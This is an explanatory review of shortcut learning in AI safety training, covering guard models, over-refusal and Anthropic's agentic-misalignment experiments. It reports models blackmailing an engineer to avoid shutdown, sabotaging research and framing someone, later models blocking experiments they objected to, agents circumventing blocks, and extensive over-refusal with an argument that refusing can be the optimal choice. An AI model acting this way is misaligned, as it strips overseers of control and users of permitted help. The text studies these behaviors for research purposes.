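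| Author of the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 96 |

GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set. The crowd workers' writing patterns also seem to be stronger in GPT-4's sentences. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the workers' sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences and 72% on new ones by the workers. Some giveaway words, such as "There", came from the examples in the instructions.

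These models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the output, so a careful developer with a current model could probably do better. The problem may still be worse than with human authors, because a dataset written by one model is like a dataset written by one worker, with no other workers to offset that worker's biases.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) list several habits they noticed in training prompts written by Anthropic's Claude models. Many system prompts began with "You are". The imagined users introduced themselves by name and wrote long, orderly messages with more background than a real person would give. The researchers asked Claude to rewrite such prompts in more varied and natural language.

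Repeated wording can produce a shortcut only if it coincides with a particular behavior. If every ethical dilemma in the training data came in a long, orderly message and every routine task in a short one, the model could learn to consider ethics only when a message was orderly.

### Training an agent with advice to users

Kutasov and colleagues studied why the Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved as agents and what training data would prevent it. Like Li and colleagues, they tested for agentic misalignment, using simulations similar to those in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*. Three scenarios gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, to sabotage research, or to frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases.

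Most of the experiments on training data used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three scenarios. To train it on similar scenarios, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, sampled the model's responses, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did nothing wrong. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's preference model worked even worse, which the researchers attribute to that model being poor at evaluating such situations.

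They then changed the responses by generating them with an additional system prompt that encouraged the model to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. They removed this prompt before training. The model still did nothing wrong in any of the transcripts they kept, but it now also explained the ethical problem. Training on responses generated with the best version of this prompt lowered the rate to about 3%, and a dataset almost three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

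The most efficient dataset looked quite different from the test. In its conversations, a user facing a dilemma asks for advice, and Claude never has to act. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the approval threshold to the people responsible for the grid.

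| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, correct actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice also had a better overall score on a separate automated audit, which covered many kinds of misbehavior, than the models trained on either set of test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios like the test, and it showed the same weakness. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence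 than the controlled experiments.

### What the new data changed

Response quality had the clearest effect. Both 30-million-token datasets contained only good behavior in scenarios like the test, so a classifier that labeled each transcript "misbehaved" or "behaved" would give every transcript in both the same label. The results were similar when the researchers reduced every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the difference was not due to size.

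Explanations may work because they rule out other interpretations of an example. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer might have misread the email, failed to notice the opportunity, or objected to coercion. A response that explains the objection makes the first two less likely. A simpler possibility is that the ordinary responses were too similar to the model's existing behavior to change it much, since the model had produced them without special instructions.

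The advice dataset gives further evidence that responses matter. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. Claude also improved the prompts, but skipping that step raised the rate only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. The content of the responses therefore mattered far more than the wording of the prompts, at least on this test.

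Variety in situations also helped. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its training data on harmlessness consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement learning tasks of this sort, added definitions of tools that the model never needed, and made the system prompts more varied, but left the users' messages unchanged. When they mixed these tasks with the originals, the model improved faster on the agent test, by a small but statistically significant amount. Because they changed the tools and the system prompts together, the improvement may not be due to the tools alone.

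Even unused tools can make a difference because almost every lesson about avoiding harm in the original data came from a conversation without tools, so the look of an ordinary chat could have become the cue for caution. A conversation that includes tools and still calls for caution is an exception to that correlation. Varying the situations can therefore rule out a shortcut when the situation itself is the cue, but it would not rule out a shortcut based on the word "bomb" if the word predicted harm in every situation.

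Kutasov and colleagues explain the original misbehavior somewhat differently. They think the model relied on pretraining in a situation that safety training hadn't covered, so it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. They also considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the misbehavior, but this is unlikely because it became slightly less common during reinforcement learning.

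Other results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name, which suggests that some of its good behavior was tied to the name "Claude". Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced misbehavior, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set of such stories and documents about the constitution, an approach similar to model spec midtraining, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

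Falling back on pretraining differs from relying on a shortcut. An NLI classifier has no earlier way of labeling sentence pairs, so on an unfamiliar pair it must apply some rule from its NLI training. A language model can already behave in many ways before safety training, and some of those behaviors may return in situations that safety training did not cover. The two can be hard to tell apart from behavior alone. A model that is careful only in chats might have learned the shortcut "be careful in chats", or it might have learned nothing about how to behave as an agent and fallen back on pretraining.

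However, the lack of agent tasks can't be the whole explanation, because training on the advice dataset almost eliminated misbehavior by agents even though Claude took no actions in its conversations. The model may have applied reasons it learned in chat to its own actions as an agent, which would fit the evidence that training can shape a general character. If so, a developer doesn't need an example of every situation, as long as the responses make clear what the examples have in common.

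This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from Anthropic's research on its own models. Anthropic wrote the training data, ran the tests and designed the audit, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its methods work. It did report its failures, including the disappointing result of training on test-like scenarios. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results.

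Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test. For Haiku 4.5, this is weak evidence of good behavior in general, because its training included scenarios built to resemble the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, built new scenarios and found that recent models from several companies, including Anthropic, still took unauthorized actions. For example, some blocked an experiment they objected to, though they usually told their colleagues what they had done. These cases show that a perfect score on the original test left other gaps undetected, but not how common such behavior is in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for situations that would provoke it.

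## Do safety-trained models rely on shortcuts when they are tested?

Pretraining, rewards and data affect how likely a model is to learn shortcuts, but only tests of the trained model can show whether it relies on them. The clearest results are for guard models, which are classifiers that developers run alongside a chat model to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe and filter them. Results for chat models themselves are harder to interpret, because a model may refuse a harmless request for reasons other than a shortcut.

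### Guard models

WildGuard is a guard model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, noticed that its safe training prompts were typically questions, such as "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?" The harmful ones tended to be commands, such as an instruction to write a blog post shaming a teenager. To find the words that distinguish the two groups, they computed for each word w and label y

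p(w, y) · log( p(y|w) / p(y) )

which is large if the word is common and occurs with the label more often than chance would predict. The five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", none of which has much to do with safety.

Tasawong and colleagues then made nonsense prompts from up to 100 words associated with the harmful label. WildGuard and a second guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these prompts as they grew longer, but not when the words were random. Words typical of safe prompts had the opposite effect, especially on NemoGuard. These tests may exaggerate how much the guards depend on single words in ordinary prompts, since a guard must choose one of two labels even for nonsense.

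WildGuard's results on ordinary benchmarks are more mixed. In the table, "safe words" is the percentage of a prompt's words that are associated with the safe label. Precision is the percentage of flagged prompts that were harmful, and recall is the percentage of harmful prompts that the guard flagged.

| Benchmark | Safe words in harmless prompts | Precision | Safe words in harmful prompts | Recall |
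|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0 | – | 9.6 | – |
| XSTest | 29.4 | 98.4 | 36.2 | 91.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5 | 92.6 | 10.6 | 85.1 |
| OR-Bench | 14.6 | 39.9 | 18.4 | 99.2 |
| ToxicChat | 10.7 | 57.4 | 8.5 | 91.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3 | 58.2 | 7.4 | 95.8 |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7 | 68.8 | 2.5 | 99.0 |

Tasawong and colleagues attribute WildGuard's low precision to harmless prompts that contain fewer safe words than its training data. Precision is highest on the two benchmarks with the most safe words, but the other four show no clear pattern. Precision also depends on how many harmless prompts a benchmark contains and how difficult they are. On XSTest, WildGuard appears to do more than match words. The harmful prompts there contain even more safe words than the harmless ones, so a keyword detector would label most of them safe, yet WildGuard flagged 91.5% of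 them.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and subtracted the guard's output on the shuffled prompt from its output on the original. When they applied the full correction to words associated with harm, average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. The words had also helped the guard classify many prompts correctly, and the correction gave it no better way to recognize those prompts.

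Guards that judge responses can learn a different shortcut, treating refusals as safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the labels in two training datasets. In WildGuardMix, which WildGuard's developers used, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". The likely cause is that developers often collect safe responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without that training. The link between refusal and the "unharmful" label is an annotation artifact, because a response can contain both a refusal and harmful instructions.

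Feng and colleagues tested whether guards use this artifact by adding a refusal sentence to 282 harmful responses and leaving the harmful content unchanged. As a control, they added sentences that contain no refusal, such as "The capital of France is Paris." The table shows the percentage of responses for which at least one of three added sentences changed the guard's classification from harmful to unharmful.

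| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe responses that offer alternatives, explain the harm or change the subject, so refusal was no longer the main sign of a safe response. This may be why the last two guards were barely affected, although the guards also differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data are not public, had the same weakness to varying degrees, and within each family the smaller model was usually more susceptible.

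The guards seem to respond to the meaning of the added sentence, not just its words. The fragment "fulfill your request" never changed WildGuard's verdict, while a complete sentence declining the request changed it in 21% of cases. Whether a response contains a refusal is part of its meaning, but it does not determine whether the response is harmful. Feng and colleagues also found that switching off a small set of internal components reduced the average rate of changed verdicts in seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards' general accuracy and their ability to recognize real refusals changed little.

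Guard models have the same broad pretraining as chat models, so these results confirm that pretraining does not prevent shortcuts when the training data lack exceptions. In other respects, guards are much like the NLI classifiers, since they learn a few labels from a fixed set of examples. Their shortcuts are therefore weak evidence of whether a policy has learned to refuse because of particular words. These shortcuts can still distort policies' test results, because researchers often use guards to grade responses. A guard that treats refusals as safe may rate a policy's response as safe even if the policy refuses and then complies.

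### Training a reasoning model to refuse

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how shortcuts developed during reinforcement learning. Their main experiments used two open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o graded the responses, giving a high reward for refusing a harmful request and a low one for complying.

Liu and colleagues tested for two cues. The first was the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message and marks who is speaking and how the model should respond. The template is the same for harmless and harmful requests, so it should not affect the decision to refuse. They measured dependence on it with the template gap, which is how much less often the model resists harmful requests when the template is missing. The second cue was sensitive vocabulary, which they tested with harmless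 prompts that resemble harmful ones.

They divide training into three phases:

- In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly, while over-refusal and the template gap both increased. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had first learned to refuse when it saw the template.
- From step 40 to step 100, the template gap narrowed but over-refusal kept rising, which they interpret as a shift from the template to sensitive words.
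- After step 100, the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal became very weak, so the model had little reason to change further.

The signal fades because of how GRPO, the algorithm that Lamparth and colleagues also used, compares a group of responses to the same prompt. It calculates the advantage of response i as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

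where Rᵢ is its reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing. Liu and colleagues used groups of four. If each response has a 99% chance of full reward and otherwise gets none, all four get full reward 96% of the time (0.99⁴), so only about one prompt in 25 still affects the policy.

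To reduce reliance on words, they hide one token of a harmful prompt at a time and measure how much the refusal's probability changes. GPT-4o then writes a harmless prompt containing the most influential tokens, and they reward the policy for answering it helpfully. To reduce reliance on the template, they also train the policy to give the same refusal when it cannot attend to the template's tokens.

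The table's results are percentages. "Resisted" is the average share of harmful requests that the model did not comply with, across three benchmarks. "Over-refusal" is also an average across three benchmarks, and it includes answers that are incomplete or carry an unwarranted warning. "Reasoning" is the average score on four tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Model and training | Resisted, with template | Resisted, without template | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
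|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before safety training | 46.4 | 45.2 | 1.7 | 67.7 |
| 7B, supervised | 90.2 | 77.4 | 48.7 | 62.1 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 99.9 | 93.4 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning with remedy | 97.1 | 93.4 | 31.0 | 65.8 |
| 14B, before safety training | 60.9 | 62.2 | 3.0 | 74.8 |
| 14B, supervised | 95.4 | 87.8 | 45.0 | 67.5 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 99.5 | 87.9 | 42.3 | 73.9 |
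| 14B, reinforcement learning with remedy | 95.0 | 91.3 | 20.3 | 76.6 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the template explained only a small part of the models' safety. The 7B model still resisted 93.4% of harmful requests without it, about twice as many as before safety training. The remedy narrowed the gap between the 7B model's resistance with and without the template, but only by making the model slightly less resistant with it. It did not raise the 93.4% figure. In the 14B model, the remedy raised resistance without the template from 87.9% to 91.3%.

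The reduction in over-refusal was much larger and came almost entirely from the harmless prompts. When Liu and colleagues left out these prompts but kept the rest of the remedy, the 7B model's over-refusal rate was 70.0%. When they kept the harmless prompts but left out the template training, over-refusal was 28.7%, but the template gap was 12.9 points, about twice the gap with ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing one cue seems to have made the policy rely more on the other, much as a length penalty shifted a policy toward overconfidence in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

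Another experiment used 150 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt that contained the same sensitive words. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the 7B model resisted 98.7% of the harmful prompts but failed to answer 94.7% of the harmless ones properly. With the remedy, it resisted 98.0% of the harmful prompts and failed on 32.7% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same procedure, so the remedy might work less well on prompts from elsewhere.

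Liu and colleagues describe the 94.7% as direct evidence of a shortcut based on words, but the paired prompts share a topic as well as vocabulary, so the model may instead have learned to refuse anything on a sensitive topic. The ordinary training runs apparently used only harmful prompts, so the model lost no reward by refusing too much. It still solved mathematics problems, so it did not refuse everything, but nothing in its safety training showed where refusals should stop.

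Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They generated the harmless prompts for supervised training using randomly chosen tokens instead of the most influential ones. Over-refusal still fell from 48.7% to 35.3%, compared with a fall to 28.0% using the influential tokens. Roughly two-thirds of the reduction therefore came from adding harmless prompts and did not require identifying the words that triggered refusals. However, random selection also made the model less resistant to harmful requests.

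Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for why safety training is prone to shortcuts. In mathematics training, answers differ from problem to problem, so a simple cue leaves a large error and training continues. In safety training, most of the desired responses are similar refusals, so a simple cue can reduce the error to almost zero before the model has learned to recognize harm. Their argument, which they call a heuristic analysis, uses a linear model in which the shortcut feature hardly varies between prompts. Such a feature could explain why a model refuses too much in general, but not why it responds to one word rather than another.

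The experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce severe over-refusal when the reward is narrow and the data contain few or no exceptions. They are weaker evidence about leading commercial models, which are much larger and may be trained with broader rewards, such as the one OpenAI uses for safe completion.

### Over-refusal in current models

XSTest is the best-known test of over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe requests and 200 prompts that are unsafe. Many studies, including *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), use refusals of the harmless prompts to measure over-refusal. Later benchmarks are larger or harder. OR-Bench, for example, has about 80,000 prompts, and its hard subset has 1,319 that seem toxic but are harmless.

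Results depend heavily on the model and the prompts. The 7B model that Liu and colleagues trained went from 0% to 70% over-refusal on a sample of XSTest after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, refuses about 89% of OR-Bench's hard subset. But Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller and older model, refused only 13% of a selection of the subset's prompts that most models in the study refused.

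Anthropic reports far lower rates on its own test prompts. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) gives 0.05% for Claude Opus 4 and 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1, a difference well within the margin of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was 0.23% of harmless requests, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the model's documentation. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, an unofficial summary of the system card (*Section 8*) gives 0.04% on harmless prompts about child safety, compared with 0.67% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

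These figures are not comparable with those for OR-Bench, whose hard subset consists entirely of prompts that look toxic. If Anthropic's harmless prompts contain alarming words reasonably often, the figures make it unlikely that current Claude models refuse whenever such a word appears. The models may still rely on shortcuts in particular areas. Claude Opus 4.5's needless refusals occurred mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, where a model might be reacting to vocabulary or might have good reason to be careful.

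Caution can cause needless refusals without any shortcut. Suppose that an answer has probability p of helping someone do harm, that such help has cost H, and that refusing a harmless request has cost R. Refusing is then the better choice when

p · H > (1 − p) · R, or equivalently p > R / (R + H)

If helping with harm is 99 times as bad as refusing needlessly, a model should refuse whenever the probability that the user means harm exceeds 1%. If it correctly estimates that 2% of the people asking a certain question mean harm, it should refuse all of them, even though 98% of those refusals are needless. An alarming word can also be legitimate evidence of intent. It becomes a shortcut only if the model gives it too much weight, or keeps relying on it when the rest of the prompt makes the intent clear.

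Changing the threshold for refusal reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Anthropic found in June 2026 that on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. In September, Anthropic reported the opposite for Claude Mythos 5.1, which rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Either result could come from a change in the threshold alone, without any change in the features the model uses.

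Better recognition of harm should reduce both unnecessary refusals and harmful responses, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. Claude Opus 5 may be an example, since Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and responded harmlessly to a high share of harmful requests. But low error rates on both types of prompt don't prove that the model uses the right features, because a shortcut can also work well on a familiar test.

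A refusal may come from a separate classifier rather than the chat model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said that it had deliberately made the model's safeguards cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger its classifiers. Such a block depends on the classifier and on a threshold the company chose. The classifier might use a shortcut, but the block alone is not evidence of one, and it doesn't show what the chat model would have done.

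### Harmful content and alarming words

A more informative test varies harm and alarming wording separately. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested harmful and harmless prompts, each with and without alarming wording, using 120 prompts for each combination. Harm raised the odds of refusal more than alarming wording did, with logistic regression coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20 respectively.

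Harm therefore multiplied the odds of refusal by e^5.12, or about 167, and alarming wording multiplied them by e^2.20, or about 9. The table shows the refusal rates these coefficients would imply for a model that refuses 1% of harmless prompts with ordinary wording.

| Prompt | Ordinary wording | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful | 63% | 94% |

This result suggests that refusal depends on both wording and harm, but mostly on harm. A policy that only matched words would refuse at similar rates in both rows, and one that responded only to harm would refuse at the same rate in both columns. But the four groups came from different collections of prompts, so they may also differ in style or in the severity of the harm. For example, the harmful prompts with alarming words might describe worse crimes.

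Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita controlled for this better by changing a single word in tests of eight open chat models with up to 27 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added an unrelated word, such as the name of a crime, to harmful requests that the models had sometimes answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also added words to harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The ten words with the strongest effect raised its refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words.

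An added word can also change what the user seems to want, which could explain these increases without a shortcut. In 98.6% of the refusals of harmless requests, Qwen3.5-4B treated the new word as part of the request. If someone asks for a birthday poem and adds a term for a violent crime, a refusal may be reasonable.

Zhang and colleagues took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing a word with little influence changed the rate by no more than 2 points. A synonym should not change how harmful a request is, so caution about the request does not easily explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence for prompt shortcuts in chat models. The models' refusals of harmful requests were also sensitive to wording.

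The evidence is limited because language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning, and a milder word can suggest a slightly different purpose. The one word also leaves many refusals unexplained, since replacing it lowered the refusal rate by 28 points at most. In those cases, the models may have relied on other words, the topic or a cautious judgment of the whole request.

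The models also differed in the words to which they were most sensitive, although sixty words were in the top 1% for all eight models. For Qwen3.5-4B, sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes had the strongest effects. "Bomb" ranked lower, with a stronger effect than about 97% of the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues did not test the models before safety training, so, as they point out, their results do not show whether that training caused the sensitivity.

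In some of the refusals that Zhao and colleagues studied, the model's activations grouped the request with harmless ones before the model refused, so caution is a poor explanation for these refusals too. Together with the synonym results, this suggests that at least some over-refusal in open models comes from a flawed connection between the request and the response rather than from a high estimate of harm.

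### Sentence structure and topic

A shortcut can also depend on sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied patterns in the order of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a name. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open model, on facts from Wikipedia, always using one sentence pattern for each type of fact. For example, facts about countries had one pattern and facts about musical or literary genres had another.

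The 13-billion-parameter version completed 94% of the facts correctly when they were written in their usual pattern, but only 40% when they were written in the pattern of another type of fact. When Shaib and colleagues kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, it still gave the expected answer 93% of the time. The smaller versions gave similar results, so the pattern often mattered more than the meaning.

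Shaib and colleagues deliberately worded the training sentences vaguely, stating little more than that two things were related. When a person had a birthplace, an occupation and a religion, the sentence pattern was often the only clue to which fact the prompt called for. A model that changed its answer when the pattern changed was therefore using the information available to it. The experiment shows that language models can learn to rely on sentence structure, but not that they rely on it over the wording when the wording is clear.

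Tests on finished models are closer to ordinary use. Shaib and colleagues tested models on sentence patterns that seemed familiar to them and on patterns that did not, using synonyms so that the models could not rely on exact wording. On a sentiment task with short messages, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85% on the familiar patterns to 48% on the unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%. Llama-4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

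These drops are probably larger than the true effect. Shaib and colleagues classed a pattern as familiar if the model had correctly answered a question that used it, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model will tend to score lower on lightly reworded versions of questions it got wrong, whatever the reason for the original mistakes. They also could not confirm whether GPT-4o and Llama-4 had trained on the data, and they did not test reasoning models.

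The safety results also have more than one possible explanation. Adding text with an unrelated sentence pattern to harmful requests made OLMo-2-7B refuse less often in some versions and more often in others. The model may have associated certain patterns with tasks that never call for refusal. But the added text also introduced another instruction, so it may have been unclear which task the model should do.

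## Which classifier tests still work on a safety policy?

McCoy and colleagues could mark each HANS answer right or wrong because the classifier gave one label per sentence pair and they knew the correct one. A safety policy may respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, and several of its responses may be acceptable. Most classifier tests can be adapted, but they need more samples, a human or automated grader, and sometimes access to the training data.

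### Adapting the tests

Hiding part of the input is the hardest test to adapt. Gururangan and colleagues could hide the premise of an NLI example, but a request has no separate parts. Deleting the end of "How do I kill a Linux process?" leaves "How do I kill", and refusing that fragment is not evidence of a shortcut. The test works better on a reward model, whose prompt and response are separate inputs. It also works on training data, where a developer can train a simple word-counting classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the response is a refusal. If single words predict refusals almost perfectly, a policy could learn a shortcut from the data, though it may not have done so.

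Another test needs no new examples. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) studied models that answer questions by copying a phrase from a passage. They split the test questions by a suspected cue, such as whether the answer appears near words from the question, and compared accuracy on the two groups. To avoid mistaking noise for a shortcut, they repeatedly drew 800 questions from each group and counted only the gap between the low end of the better group's accuracy range and the high end of the worse group's.

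A developer can split harmless prompts in the same way, by whether they contain alarming words, and compare refusal rates. But prompts with alarming words may really be harder to judge, which could explain part of any difference. Mikula and colleagues measured the same gap in human answers to see how much of it came from the questions themselves. To do this for a policy, people would have to decide which prompts deserve a refusal without seeing the model's response.

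Challenge sets like HANS carry over most directly, and XSTest is already one for refusals. Such sets lose value once developers train on similar prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that produced none of the training data. OpenAI also built some tests after training had finished. In one, the model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error and should not look for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for one in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

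Counterfactual training data can test for a shortcut as well as correct it. If adding harmless prompts with alarming words sharply reduces over-refusal, the original data probably lacked such prompts. With a classifier, the developer only has to edit the input and correct the label. A policy also needs a good response to each new prompt, or a reward that recognizes one, and the developer must retrain it, which is practical for small models but expensive for large ones.

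### Testing a pair of prompts

Minimally edited pairs give the most direct evidence of a prompt shortcut, provided the edit leaves the meaning unchanged. Suppose a developer asks a small model how to "kill" a frozen program and how to "stop" one, and samples 50 responses to each prompt. The model refuses 30 times with "kill" and 15 times with "stop", so the refusal rates are 60% and 30%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary if the developer repeated the test, is

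√( 0.6 · 0.4/50 + 0.3 · 0.7/50 ) ≈ 0.095

The difference of 0.30 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.49.

With one response per prompt, the developer could easily have missed the effect. If the true rates are 60% and 30%, both prompts get the same treatment 46% of the time. The model refuses only the "stop" prompt 12% of the time, which would suggest the opposite of the truth. A classifier avoids this problem because it computes the probability of each label directly. The corresponding quantity for a policy is

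P(refusal | x) = sum of π(y|x) over every response y that counts as a refusal

There are far too many such responses to add up, so the developer has to estimate the sum by sampling. Turning off the randomness doesn't help, because it produces only one response and doesn't show how often the others occur.

Detecting rare failures takes even more samples. If a policy complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, a test of 50 samples has about a 60% chance of showing no failure, but a user can keep trying. OpenAI therefore reports some results over repeated attempts. The security company Gray Swan estimated that attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios with GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

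Sampling each prompt 50 times still shows only how the model treats this pair of prompts. Suppose the true effect of alarming words varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2. One pair sampled 50 times then estimates the average effect with a standard error of about 0.22. Sampling 50 pairs once each also takes 100 responses, but lowers the standard error to about 0.10. Testing many pairs is therefore the better way to find out whether a policy generally relies on alarming words, although repeated sampling is better for diagnosing a single prompt.

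A refusal rate can also miss the effect entirely. In the following invented results, the model refuses both prompts equally often.

| Word in the prompt | Full answers | Vague or incomplete answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 35 | 0 | 15 |
| "Kill" | 10 | 25 | 15 |

The refusal rate is 30% in both rows, but the share of full answers falls from 70% to 20%. Harmful prompts have the opposite problem, since a response may open with a refusal and then give the harmful instructions. Refusal rates are even less informative under safe completion, because a partial answer may be what the developer wants.

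OpenAI's main measure for harmful requests is whether the response is allowed under its safety policy, and it checks separately for needless refusals and judgmental caveats. A test of agents may need finer categories. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model blocks an agent's action, and the agent can then stop, look for a safer alternative, retry something similar or exploit a gap in the blocking system. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and exploited a gap in 0.3%. A single failure rate would not distinguish retrying a similar action from exploiting a gap, which is a more serious violation.

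### Can the grader be trusted?

Another language model usually sorts the responses into these categories when there are thousands of them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) applies two terms from the social sciences to such graders. A reliable grader gives consistent scores, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. More samples reduce random errors but not a consistent bias. The paper cites evidence that language models often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in their instructions, and confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. Agreement with human graders is only limited reassurance, because the human judgments may be inconsistent or measure something else.

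The clearest evidence on safety graders is that some of Feng and colleagues' guard models often classified a harmful response as safe when it also contained a refusal.

Length also affects scores on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well and how safely models answer clinicians' questions. OpenAI notes that longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria, so it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. GPT-6 Astra's answers were shorter, and its score fell less, from 68.2 to 64.7. Some of the extra length may have been useful, so the adjustment could also penalize quality.

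Information about the author can affect a grade too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 graded the same transcripts of bad behavior more leniently when told that Claude had written them, but only by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. This is a bias toward the stated author, not the style of the response.

Even a modest grading bias can make a paired test show a shortcut that doesn't exist. Suppose the model refuses both prompts 30% of the time, but the word "kill" in one of them makes it add a warning to half of its answers. If the grader mistakes half of those answers for refusals, the measured refusal rate for that prompt will be 30% + 70% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 47.5%. The developer would see a 17.5-point difference in refusals where there is none, and more samples would make the mistake look more certain. The grader's average accuracy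 may still be high, so people should check its verdicts separately for each version of the prompt.

### What happens outside the test?

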